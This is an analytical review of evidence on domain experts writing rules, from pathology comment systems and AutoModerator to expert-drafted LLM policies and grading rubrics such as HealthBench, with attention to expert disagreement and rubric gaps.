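Leaving the rules to programmers also has risks. In 2008, the law professor Danielle Citron described how programmers had encoded more than 900 rules incorrectly in Colorado's public benefits system, so that it in effect applied rules that had never been enacted. Any assessment of how well experts write rules on their own should take into account the errors programmers make when translating for them.

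RegelSpraak and Catala are domain-specific languages, meaning programming languages made for a single field that use its terms. Markus Voelter, a software engineer, builds such languages for companies and has watched many specialists learn them. In *Programming vs. That Thing Subject Matter Experts Do* (2021), he argues that experts who use one must learn to communicate clearly and unambiguously with a computer. This takes some skills usually considered programming, but in his view it does not turn the experts into programmers.

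Voelter draws on experience and offers no measurements, and his business depends on experts being able to learn these languages. His distinction still matters here, because if experts can learn the skills in days, as the pathologists' training suggests, then being unable to program at the start doesn't determine what they can write a month later.

### Forum moderators and home automations

Reddit leaves most moderation of its discussion forums to volunteers, who can write rules for AutoModerator, a program that removes or flags posts. These volunteers are domain experts of a kind, because they know their forum's customs better than anyone at the company. But they have to write the rules in a configuration file with a strict format, and the more powerful rules use regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text.

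Shagun Jhaver and colleagues interviewed 16 moderators from five large forums for a study published in 2019. In each forum, a few moderators with technical skills tended to write the rules, and the others depended on them. The rules saved the volunteers a lot of work but also removed harmless posts, because they matched patterns of words without considering context. A hypothetical health forum might block the word "overdose" to stop people from encouraging self-harm, and remove a worried parent's question. The parent could write to the moderators, who would then restore the post and perhaps refine the rule. The study did not measure how often the rules were wrong.

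In home automation, the people who set up the rules usually live with them, so there is no such division of labor. *How Risky are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* examined 732 applets (IFTTT's name for its trigger-action rules) that 28 people had installed, an average of 26 each. Earlier research had looked at applets without their users and classed a large share as potentially risky because they could leak private information or let outsiders trigger them. This study found that significantly fewer posed a realistic risk to the people who had installed them. Those people were mostly unconcerned, even after the researchers explained the possible harm.

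This supports the finding of McCall and colleagues that users do not always object to what security tools flag. The study also found that many applets monitored family, friends or neighbors, who might not know about it, a problem that neither the users nor the earlier tools had considered. For example, an owner can be happy with a rule that records every visitor at the door. The study assessed risks but did not check whether each applet did what its user intended, so it does not show how many of the 732 were correct.

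### Why the pathologists did better

The pathology laboratories have the best record, and they also had the most favorable conditions. The table compares the cases on four of them.

| Rules | Scope | Feedback on real cases | Protection of past verdicts | Review by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology comments | One family of tests | Immediate, until a report type goes out unchecked | Yes, for stored cases | Staff who read the reports |
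| Spreadsheets | Anything the author likes | Immediate, but often with no known right answer | None unless the author adds checks | Rare |
| Clinical alerts | One warning each | Good for unwanted alerts, poor for missing ones | Depends on the hospital's testing | Usual before release |
| RegelSpraak | A tax or a part of one | From test cases before release | From rerunning the tests | Analysts, lawyers and developers |
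| AutoModerator | One forum | From complaints about removed posts | None built in | Other moderators and users |
| Home applets | One household | Good if the effect is visible | None | Rare |

No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so the table can't show which matters most, but feedback looks like the best candidate. Spreadsheet authors and pathologists both see their rules' output at once. A pathologist can tell from the test results whether a comment is right, whereas someone writing a budget uses a formula because they don't know the answer. The amiodarone alert was a narrow rule from a hospital with plenty of expert reviewers, and it still failed silently because nobody saw the cases it missed.

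Narrow scope probably helps as well. A laboratory report usually contains no more than 20 results, most of them numbers, and the expert only has to attach a comment. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes a British company, Erudine, that used the same method to replace old business software. Its analysts had to construct complicated outputs for each case, which was a far bigger job than picking out a distinguishing feature. The company failed, reportedly because customers did not pay their bills, but the appendix includes speculation that the complexity was also a problem.

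This is encouraging for the pharmacist, though the checking could take a lot of work. An assistant that only suggests doses has a narrow task, and a pharmacist can usually tell at a glance whether a suggestion is right. But staff at the laboratory described above read thousands of reports before they released most of them without reading them, and that was for one family of tests, with inputs that the software could compare exactly. If nurses can ask the assistant anything in their own words, two cases may differ in so many ways that a list of differences is not much help.

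### Failures that nobody writes up

Most of the favorable evidence on ripple-down rules comes from people with a stake in the method. Compton invented it and, according to a footnote in *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, has a small shareholding in Pacific Knowledge Systems. Many of the figures in the paper's appendix come from the company's website. The appendix lists only systems that reached routine use, so it would leave out a laboratory that tried the method for a month and gave up. In all but one of the listed cases, someone with previous experience of the method championed it. Experts may therefore need such a person on hand, even if they write every rule themselves.

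Other laboratories seem to have used rules less extensively. An article in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, described well-integrated expert systems as the exception. It quoted a pathologist, Dr. Edwards, who had found that laboratories tended to use the basic rule features in their information systems very narrowly. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* leaves open whether experts in other fields would keep adding rules for years.

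Spreadsheet research has less commercial interest behind it but a similar gap in its evidence. According to *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, nobody had observed people in the field closely enough to see them make errors, and laboratory results may not apply there. The audits examine finished spreadsheets, and volunteers may submit their better ones.

In all these cases, the recorded errors are those that somebody noticed. To find the rest, researchers would have to have independent experts judge a random sample of verdicts, including those that nobody questioned. Compton describes a study of this kind for Valab, a rival product that decides which laboratory results may go out unchecked. Experts judged 591 blood reports, a full day's work for one laboratory, and Valab had released 29% of the reports that they would jointly have held back. But the experts disagreed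 with each other, and the share of reports they would have released without a check ranged from 75% to 95%.

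## Experiments with experts who write instructions for language models

A language model takes instructions in ordinary English, so a pharmacist can write rules for one without learning a notation or waiting for somebody to set up a rule editor. The experiments on how well this works are recent and mostly small. In some, experts added rules the developers lacked, and in some, experts were happy with the result. Neither finding shows whether the rules make the model give the answers the experts intended, including in cases they never looked at.

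### The OpenAI workshops

From January to April 2024, OpenAI ran 19 online workshops in which nine mental health experts, all with a postgraduate degree in clinical psychology, drafted an LLM policy for conversations about users' mental health. Feng, Kuo and colleagues observed the workshops and describe them in *PolicyPad* (2025). The experts sorted example user messages into categories, proposed rules in a shared spreadsheet, merged similar rules and voted on them.

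The experts had no model that followed their draft, so they could not see how their rules would change a model's answers. One of the group's rules barred the model from playing down a user's feelings, because a therapist can sometimes do this helpfully but a model would have trouble telling when. One expert worried that a rule that sounds good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The experts could have pasted their rules into a public chatbot, but Feng and colleagues did not see anyone do this.

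The experts also spent a lot of time on wording. They were more productive when they had a sample conversation to discuss. When a user mentioned dark thoughts, one expert wanted the model to ask how severe they were and how long they had lasted. Another suggested asking the user to rate their safety from zero to ten, and a third wanted the model to find out what the user could afford before recommending a therapist.

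### A tool for trying out a draft

Feng and colleagues then built PolicyPad, a shared document with a set of sample conversations beside it. A group uses it roughly like this:

1. The experts read the conversations and write rules in the document.
2. The software gives the document to a language model, Llama 3.3, as its standing instructions. Each expert can regenerate the model's last answer in a conversation, or continue the conversation, to see what the draft changes.
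3. If an answer still looks wrong, the group can rewrite the answer instead of the rule. Another model, o4-mini, then suggests a rule that should lead to answers like the rewritten one.
4. When the group saves the draft, the software regenerates the answers to all the conversations. It also checks the draft against a list of standards, such as clear wording and the use of insights from professional practice.

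Twenty-two experts tested the tool in eight groups of two to four. Ten worked in mental health and averaged 10.5 years of experience, and five of these ten had been in the OpenAI workshops. The other twelve were legal experts who averaged 5.6 years of experience, and nine of them were still studying for a degree. Feng and colleagues recorded how often participants used generative AI but not whether they could program.

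Each group wrote two parts of a policy, one on the model's tone and one on firm limits on its behavior. They used PolicyPad for one part and a simpler editor for the other. The simpler editor had the same shared document and a chatbot that followed it, but no built-in conversations, suggested rules or list of standards. After a demonstration, the groups had 25 minutes for each part.

### More new rules, but no higher ratings

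To find out whether the experts' rules were new, Feng and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and principles from earlier workshops with legal experts. GPT-4.1 judged each rule three times, using different definitions of novelty. If it called a rule new all three times, two of the researchers made the final decision. At first they agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41), but they resolved nearly all their differences through discussion.

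| | PolicyPad | Simpler editor |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written (worked out from the percentages) | 77 | 55 |
| New rules | 40 | 10 |
| Share that was new | 51.9% | 18.2% |
| Typical rating for covering important points (out of 5) | 4 | 4 |
| Typical rating for agreement with the policy (out of 5) | 4 | 4 |
| Correct verdicts on unseen cases | Not measured | Not measured |

Many of the new rules covered when the model should refer someone to a human professional, what it should find out before helping, and how early it should warn users that the conversation isn't confidential. This is good evidence that experts know things that general policies leave out but should include.

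PolicyPad's own contribution is less clear. The list of standards seems to have been part of PolicyPad only. Its instruction to draw on professional practice is close to asking for rules a general policy wouldn't have. Some rules also came from o4-mini, and Feng and colleagues don't report how many of the 40 new ones did.

A rule could count as new even if it was bad. The ratings are partial evidence of quality, because each expert rated a policy written by another group in the same field. The experts liked the policies from both tools about equally, so the extra new rules did not noticeably raise their opinion.

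Nobody tested whether the rules gave the intended verdicts on new cases. The experts saw the model's answers improve, and one lawyer was pleased that they covered everything the group had discussed. But these were mainly answers to the five conversations the group had available while drafting the rules. A proper test would score the model's answers to new conversations against the experts' own verdicts, as with the pharmacist's 100 requests.

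### Two of the experts' rules on awkward cases

One legal group wanted the model to "require the user to indicate their jurisdiction before providing full responses". The law does differ from place to place, but users may not know which jurisdiction matters. Suppose a woman who lives in New York was hurt in a car crash in New Jersey and asks how long she has to sue. She gives her jurisdiction as New York, which satisfies the rule, and the model tells her she has three years. She may have to sue in New Jersey, where the limit is generally two. Another group's rule would have handled this better because it required the model to ask where and when the events happened.

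A different legal group wrote a rule that the model may answer a user who asks "what can I do" but must leave "what should I do" to a lawyer. Suppose a tenant asks, "Should I go to my eviction hearing tomorrow?" Read literally, the rule requires the model to refer the tenant to a lawyer, whom the tenant may not be able to reach in time. Almost any lawyer would want the model to say yes, because a tenant who misses the hearing could lose their home. A user who gets no answer can also get around the rule by asking again with "can" in place of "should".

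Both cases are hypothetical, and a language model might handle them sensibly despite the wording. If anyone in the groups had thought of these cases, they could have tested them in PolicyPad within a minute.

### Easy agreement

The experts accepted every rule that o4-mini suggested. They had some reason to, because each suggestion was based on an answer the group had just rewritten, and they could edit it afterwards. One participant liked the suggestions even when they were not quite right, because they led to other ideas. Still, a group that accepts every suggestion provides little protection against wrong ones. Some would probably get through because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions too readily.

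Participants also rarely challenged each other. Feng and colleagues suspect that participants wanted to be polite, especially to people they had just met. But the groups differed from one another. Some mental health experts thought that a model could stand in for a therapist while someone waits for an appointment, and others did not want it to act like a therapist at all. Legal experts disagreed about whether the model should suggest what a user could do next, although the participants in an earlier study had unanimously opposed this. Two legal groups questioned whether lawyers' professional rules apply to AI. One participant pointed out that if the rules did apply, the model could not suggest answers at all.

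A policy written by three experts who get along may mostly reflect which three experts were chosen. A company that combined the groups' policies would also have to resolve conflicts. One mental health group wanted the model to explain the limits of confidentiality early and ask whether the user had questions about them. Another wanted it to give crisis contacts with little other text when a user is in great distress. The model can't do both well if a user's first message is about suicide.

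### Lawyers who edited the rules in Word

IBM Research tried giving experts more structure. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, describe a file format in which each risk has a list of things a reply cannot contain and a list of things it may contain. Both lists are in plain English. Other fields specify the type of reply and an error code for the software. The pharmacist's rule might look like this (the content is invented and the layout simplified):

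`risk: dose for a child with no recorded weight`
`reply type:`
`reply cannot contain: a dose`
`reply may contain: a request for the child's weight`

The two lists prompt the author to say what is allowed as well as what is forbidden, which the pharmacist's "unless" left unclear. Some cases, such as a link to a dosing table, are still on neither list.

In the first of two experiments, five people discussed 102 ready-made policies, and a sixth, who had authority over such decisions at the company, approved or rejected the results. The participants included legal experts, security specialists and AI scientists, so this was not a test of domain experts alone. They cut the list to 80 policies, mostly by removing duplicates and regrouping risks. The legal experts were more careful about vocabulary and often brought documents to support their changes. They commented in meetings or chat messages,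 while the technical staff preferred the software developers' issue tracker.

In the second experiment, three other legal experts wrote a policy from scratch. One received an introduction to the format, with the approved policies as examples, then wrote a draft and revised it with the other two. They understood the format easily, but they copied the files into Microsoft Word so they could edit the text and track each other's changes. Lawyers already have a good way of reviewing text together, and they will probably not use a tool that doesn't support it.

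The legal experts also left some fields empty, including the type of reply. Baracaldo and colleagues consider these technical details that software developers can add later. That seems right for an error code, but the type of reply can be an outright refusal, a partial answer or a transfer to a human. For the pharmacist's rule, a developer who fills in that field is making a clinical decision.

Neither experiment compared a model's answers with the verdicts the legal experts had in mind. Baracaldo and colleagues used the finished policies to generate training examples, and report that they successfully trained models to comply with the policies. Their conclusions about the experts, however, rest on what participants said and the policies participants produced. The experiments had nine participants in all, and Baracaldo and colleagues call for larger experiments.

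### What experts put in a rubric

Experts can also influence a model by writing the criteria used to grade its answers. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared criteria from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users who had previously received help from such professionals, and five language models. None of the professionals had written criteria for a language model before. Everyone first wrote criteria after reading only a user's request, then revised them after seeing three answers to it.

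For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted the model to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fiber and protein. A lay user wanted a list of every ingredient. A language model wrote a criterion that required a "detailed assessment" of the added sugars but set no limit. A grader could apply the dietitian's criterion without knowing anything about nutrition.

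Experts also thought of things that the others missed. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions, while the lay users and models wrote none. In other cases, the experts' preferences contradicted the models' criteria. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could do the rest, while a model's criterion required a breakdown of all the next steps. The models were early ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from very short instructions. Current models might well write better criteria, but they would still have to guess how a particular teacher likes to give hints.

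A precise criterion can still be wrong. One dietitian wrote that an answer for a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease should give a daily fluid goal, in ounces, of half the woman's body weight in pounds. At 130 pounds, that is 65 ounces, or just under two liters. For a patient who weighs 300 pounds, the same rule would give a goal of more than four liters a day, which could be dangerous for a person with heart failure. The dietitian wrote the criterion for the first patient, but its wording does not limit it to her. Szymanski and colleagues studied what kinds of criteria people write, but did not test whether grading by them separates good answers from bad ones.

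### Criteria that change during grading

People often change their minds about what a good answer is when they start grading answers. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They asked nine software developers to write checks for a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other names from tweets. The participants graded some of the model's answers, and software looked for checks that matched their grades.

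Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, while others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of the latter at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most items were proper nouns. One of the two also gave a bad grade to an answer that seemed fine, to be consistent with earlier grades.

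Participants also discovered that they meant different things by the same words. They all wanted a rule against hashtags, but if a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant did not want the model to list Nike, while another wanted it listed without the hash sign. The software gave both participants the same check, which looked for a hash sign and matched only the second participant's grades.

Criteria drift makes it harder to say whether a rule is correct, because correctness depends on the verdicts the author intended. If those verdicts change during grading, the error rate depends on when the author is asked for them. Sometimes they change because the author is learning. The pharmacist, for example, might not have had a view on parents' estimates of a child's weight until a request contained one. But in the proper-noun case, the developers relaxed their standard after seeing what the model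 could do. If a pharmacist did the same, the model's answers would match the rule better but would be no safer.

Seeing answers had both good and bad effects on the criteria that the dietitians and teachers wrote. When an answer recommended a paleo diet, a dietitian added a criterion against it, whereas the language models in the study never added criteria in response to mistakes or gaps. The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable language before they saw any answers and an average of 4.2 afterwards, so the answers reminded them of something they had overlooked. But experts, lay users and models also began to ask for features that the answers happened to have, such as bulleted lists. Experts can keep the benefit and limit the damage by writing down their criteria before they see any answers and explaining each later change.

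Drift may be weaker in some projects. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that built a chatbot with experts in teaching, and reports no major structural changes to the criteria after the experts had tried the chatbot. The developers then looked for criteria on which the models they were comparing scored differently. This is a reasonable way to choose between models, but it has little to do with what matters most to a teacher, because a criterion that every model meets is useless for the comparison even if breaking it would harm a student.

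### Rules, examples and prompts

The best test of whether people's instructions work did not involve experts. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) recruited 37 people with little knowledge of programming, nearly all university students. Each participant imagined running a YouTube channel and built filters to remove unwanted comments from videos about gun control. The filters only had to match the participant's own preferences, so each participant was the sole authority on what was correct.

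The participants first labelled 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", which gave the researchers an answer key for each person. They then had 15 minutes for each of three methods: labelling more examples for a program to learn from, writing rules that match combinations of words, and describing the unwanted comments in a prompt for GPT-4.

Prompts caught the most unwanted comments, with recall 23 percentage points higher than rules and about 20 points higher than labelling. Precision did not differ significantly between prompts and rules, and overall accuracy was almost identical for all three methods.

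Participants wanted to remove an average of 35 of the 100 comments, so prompts caught about eight more of those 35 than rules did. If accuracy stayed the same, prompts must also have removed roughly eight more comments that participants wanted to keep. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether it is worse to miss an unwanted comment or to remove a wanted one. Someone who gets a lot of abuse would probably prefer the prompt, but a moderator who doesn't want to silence people might not.

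Prompts were also quick to write but hard to improve. On average, participants came within 5% of their best overall result after five minutes, and precision did not get better after that. They had trouble explaining fine distinctions, such as the difference between a threat and a comment that merely contains the word "shoot". One participant could not work out why their prompt removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the model still let it through.

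To get more control, several participants made their prompts more like the other methods by listing forbidden words or adding examples. They found labelling easiest when they sensed what they disliked but couldn't define it. Rules were easiest for a specific topic, and prompts for a preference that was clear but general. When Wang and colleagues asked which method they would use in real life, there was no clear favorite, even though prompts had higher recall.

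A domain expert might benefit from the same mixture. The pharmacist could describe the purpose of the dosing rule in a prompt, list the drugs that need a recent weight, and add the toddler as an example. But a prompt for a hospital assistant would have to be far more accurate than a filter for rude comments, and 15 minutes of work by students cannot show whether a pharmacist could write one that accurate.

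### Learning to say what is missing

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2023) is the best-known study of people who struggle with prompts. Ten people with no expertise in prompting tried to improve a chatbot that guided users through a recipe. They changed their instructions haphazardly, often judged a change by a single conversation, and expected the chatbot to understand them as a person would. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, a model no longer in use, whose output could change greatly with small changes in wording. This explains some of their difficulties, but not their habit of testing too little.

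Ma, Peng and colleagues (2024) separated these problems more clearly in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* They recruited 30 people with little or no background in language technology, from fields such as psychology, literature and mechanical engineering. Participants looked at examples of a finished program, such as a travel adviser or a game of tic-tac-toe, and wrote a prompt to reproduce it. The score was the average of two percentages: the share of the program's requirements that the prompt stated correctly, and the share of the desired features that appeared in GPT-4o's output.

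Before training, participants scored between 20% and 25%. Half of them then spent 40 minutes watching a video about prompting and practicing with ChatGPT, which raised their average by less than one percentage point. The other half spent the same amount of time practicing only how to state requirements, with a tutoring program that pointed out what they had missed or got wrong. Their average rose from 22% to 41%.

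Nearly all of that improvement came from participants omitting fewer requirements. Missing requirements fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per person, while wrong ones rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. Structured questions had helped the surgeons similarly. But the tutoring program could point out omissions only because it had a complete list of requirements, and no such list exists for a rule that a pharmacist is writing for the first time. The participants also had to work out somebody else's requirements from examples, whereas an expert starts out knowing more of them. The surgeons' omissions suggest that this is only a partial advantage.

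To see what a better model changes, Ma and colleagues gave the same prompts to o3-mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers. Output quality rose by 9.7 percentage points, and its correlation with the quality of the stated requirements rose from 0.71 to 0.80. Good requirements mattered more with the newer model because it was better at doing what people had asked for.

They also tried software meant to improve prompts automatically. It sometimes added common requirements, such as a message for a tied game, but it never added the unusual requirement to cross out the winning cells to any of the 51 prompts that lacked it. It also introduced mistakes, such as changing lettered lists to numbered ones for four of the five people who had asked for letters.

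GPT-4o and o3-mini are several generations old, and current models probably fill in more of what people forget to say. They can also produce clarifying questions, although Ma and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because a model with a strong default may not detect that anything is missing. How well such questions work should depend on what kind of knowledge is missing. A good model may well request the age of a recorded weight because toddlers grow quickly, but somebody has to tell it that this particular hospital accepts weights up to three months old.

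## Expert-written rubrics and policies in use: agreement and interpretation

Few of those experiments had more than 40 participants. Since 2025, AI companies and researchers have had hundreds of doctors, lawyers and financial specialists write criteria for grading models' answers. This work is large enough to measure how often experts agree and what their criteria miss.

### From criteria to a score

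Each criterion in a rubric carries points, which are negative if the criterion describes something harmful. A grader, usually a language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most points an answer could earn. Rubrics can be long. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes one with ten criteria for a single request from an emergency doctor about new guidance on cardiac arrest.

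The following rubric is invented. A nurse asks for a dose of paracetamol for a two-year-old whose recorded weight is eight months old, and the pharmacist writes three criteria:

- Asks for a new weight: +6
- Points out that the recorded weight is eight months old: +4
- Gives a dose based on the old weight: -10

| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the old weight and asks for a new one | 6 + 4 | 100% |
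| Only asks for a new weight | 6 | 60% |
| Does both, but adds a dose based on the old weight "for now" | 6 + 4 - 10 | 0% |
| Does both, but adds that toddlers can safely take ten times the usual dose | 6 + 4 | 100% |

The last answer is the most dangerous, but it gets full marks because the pharmacist didn't think of a criterion against it. The weights matter too, since the third answer would score 50% if the penalty were 5 points instead of 10.

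Developers also use rubrics to train models. The model produces several answers to a request, the grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A gap in the rubric can therefore change the model's behavior as well as its published score. In *ClinAlign* (2026), training with rubrics that doctors had revised worked better than training with the automatic drafts on six of seven measures. One of the two scores on HealthBench, a set of medical test conversations, rose from 46.9 to 51.0. Rubrics that software derived from general health principles did just as well on that score (51.1), so a doctor may not need to revise every rubric.

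### How often doctors agree

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known set of expert rubrics. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 doctors who had practiced in 60 countries. The doctors wrote criteria for individual conversations and weighted them from -10 to 10. HealthBench also has 34 "consensus criteria" that apply to many conversations.

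To check the grading, OpenAI had doctors judge whether answers met these 34 criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, from 186 doctors. In nearly all cases, two doctors had judged the same answer by the same criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Agreement in 77.5% of cases sounds high, but the doctors also marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two doctors who picked "met" at random that often would agree in about 65% of cases:

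`0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23 = 0.65`

The doctors' agreement was only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. OpenAI's own analysis put agreement between doctors at 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives equal weight to the rarer "not met" verdicts. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as a grader, agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other.

These figures cover only the 34 shared criteria. The data don't show how often doctors would agree on the other 48,500 or so.

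Differences between individual doctors, such as how strict or lenient they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Doctors disagreed in 28% of cases when the user's message was ambiguous or left out something important, but in only 13% when it was clear. The rate was also 13% when the message was clear but the medical evidence was uncertain. So doctors seem to agree fairly well on how to handle an open medical question, but less well on what to do when a fact is missing, such as a child's weight. However, this distinction explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

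Some doctors may also have disagreed with themselves. No doctor in the data judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists judged the same biopsies twice. For one borderline diagnosis, they repeated their earlier verdict only 53% of the time.

### Responses to distressed users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports similar figures for mental health. The company wrote detailed guides to how its models should respond to users with signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal responses or rating the models' responses. Outside experts also reviewed the company's definitions and policies, so the clinicians' role was closer to checking a specification than writing one.

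Psychiatrists and psychologists then judged more than 1,800 responses. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. The company didn't publish how many responses each clinician rejected, so we can't correct these figures for chance. It had also picked difficult conversations, and clinicians might agree more about ordinary ones.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that mental health experts who learn from the same guidelines still disagree about responses because each judges by a personal framework that also reflects their clinical experience, life and culture. Biological tests rarely settle such disagreements.

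### Why disagreement limits correctness

Suppose a second pharmacist judges the 100 requests from the dosing example and disagrees with the first on 20 of them. A rule can give only one verdict per request, so on each of those 20 it will be wrong by one pharmacist's standard. A rule that matches the first pharmacist perfectly will have a 20% error rate by the second's standard. However the rule is worded, the two error rates will average at least 10%.

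In general, if two experts disagree on a share d of cases, the highest possible average agreement between a rule and the two experts is

`1 - d/2`

With HealthBench's disagreement rate of 22.5%, a rule's average agreement with two doctors can be at most about 89%. A rule that matched one doctor 95% of the time could match the other at most 82.5% of the time.

This limit applies when several experts share a specification. A rule can still give every verdict its own author intended. A hospital therefore has to decide whose judgment counts, or restrict the rule to cases on which its experts agree and send the rest to a person. When experts disagree because a fact is missing, a rule that makes the assistant ask for it may remove the disagreement.

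### Newer rubrics in medicine, law and finance

HealthBench now has several successors and rivals. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) describes HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians, and MentalHealthBench, which has conversations in 11 languages. *ClinConsensus* (2026) is a Chinese benchmark with exactly 30 criteria for each case. An answer gets no credit unless it meets a minimum number of criteria, a threshold the designers set with doctors' help.

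| Set | Conversations or cases | Criteria written or curated by experts | Average per conversation or case |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | about 11, because some criteria recur |
| HealthBench Professional | 525 | 1,135 | about 2 |
| MentalHealthBench | 1,215 | 5,262 | about 4 |
| ClinConsensus | 2,500 | 75,000 | 30 |

*PRBench* (2025) required its law and finance experts to write criteria that each covered one thing and that most readers would apply the same way. Another expert then reviewed each rubric, marking every criterion "agree" or "disagree", and the reviewers agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This is much higher than the agreement among doctors, but the task was easier, because an expert can accept a criterion as reasonable without knowing whether a particular answer meets it. The experiments on checking specifications also found that people tend to approve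 rules too readily. Moreover, approving every criterion in a rubric doesn't reveal which ones are missing.

Expert criteria seem to make grading more accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that a model's grading became about 27% more accurate on one benchmark when expert criteria replaced ones written by a model.

### Errors that rubrics miss

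*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical rubrics detect serious mistakes. One language model answered medical questions, and another added one error to each answer. There were 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses and drugs that were unsafe for the patient. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

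The two versions most often got the same score. If the errors had no effect on scores, the original answer would score higher 50% of the time, counting a tie as half. The figure was 60% for HealthBench's rubrics and only slightly above 50% for HealthBench Professional's.

Rubrics detected errors best when a criterion named the detail that the error altered. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors they detected least well, even though the reviewers agreed that these errors mattered. A plausible reason is that a doctor who writes "recommends paracetamol" may not think to rule out a dose a hundred times too high.

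The researchers added a criterion for each kind of error, which caught 91% of the made-up evidence and 62% of the wrong treatments but also flagged real studies as fabricated. They then tested software that looked up each claim online, using pairs of answers that the rubrics had scored equally. It flagged about 78% of the inserted errors, but also at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had checked the originals for mistakes, so some of those flags may have been right.

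### Counting faulty criteria

Dixit and Hosseini used language models to search the rubrics of HealthBench Professional for faults. The first four rows of the table give shares of the benchmark's 1,135 criteria, and the last row gives a share of its 525 conversations.

| Fault | GPT-5.4 | Majority of five model setups |
|---|---|---|
| Too rigid, or tests the wrong thing | 65% | 56% |
| Subjective wording | 41% | 16% |
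| Several requirements in one criterion | 30% | 11% |
| A claim the grader has no good way to check | 23% | 21% |
| The rubric lacks a criterion that the request implies | 98% | 89% |

These alarming numbers are weak evidence about the doctors' work because the models agreed only slightly on which criteria were faulty, and no doctor reviewed the models' judgments. Each conversation also had about two criteria, so it is easy to think of another that the rubric could have included.

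Dixit and Hosseini have better evidence on criteria that combine several requirements. Suppose a criterion gives 9 points for doing "at least one" of three things. An answer that does one of them gets all 9 points, but it would get only 3 if each thing were a separate criterion worth 3 points. When the researchers split such criteria and regraded the same answers, scores for the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points. Splitting criteria that required "all" of several things raised scores by 19 points, because answers could get partial credit. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change.

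They recommend splitting combined criteria, but acknowledge that "at least one of" may be what the author meant. The pharmacist, for example, might want the assistant either to ask for a new weight or to pass the request to a colleague. If this criterion were split in two, an answer that did only one of these would lose half the points, even though it did what the pharmacist wanted.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. The expert panel that judged this was GPT-5.5 playing five different experts. The result therefore shows that the model's judgments of what matters differed from those of the human experts who wrote the rubrics, and real experts would have to determine which were right.

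### How models read the same rule

A model following a policy has to interpret the text, because a policy has no points to add up. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a judge's work. A model usually gets only the rule, without the precedents, appeals and established principles of interpretation that limit how far judges can differ.

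The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five openly available models then judged whether responses from real chatbot conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", there was disagreement in more than 85% of the conversations.

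To measure how evenly the judges divided, He and colleagues used entropy. If a share p of the judges consider a response compliant, and a share q do not, the entropy is

`-p × log2(p) - q × log2(q)`

It is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 for a 4-1 split and 0.97 for a 3-2 split.

The researchers tried two remedies from law. One was to tell the models how to interpret the rule, using 12 strategies such as reading the text narrowly or following its broad purpose. This usually reduced disagreement, though the best strategy varied by rule.

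The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. Software tried many versions of five rules and kept those on which the 12 strategies gave the most consistent verdicts. The rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty became a rule that it must not "promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. (The paper's discussion of this example has the two versions the wrong way round.)

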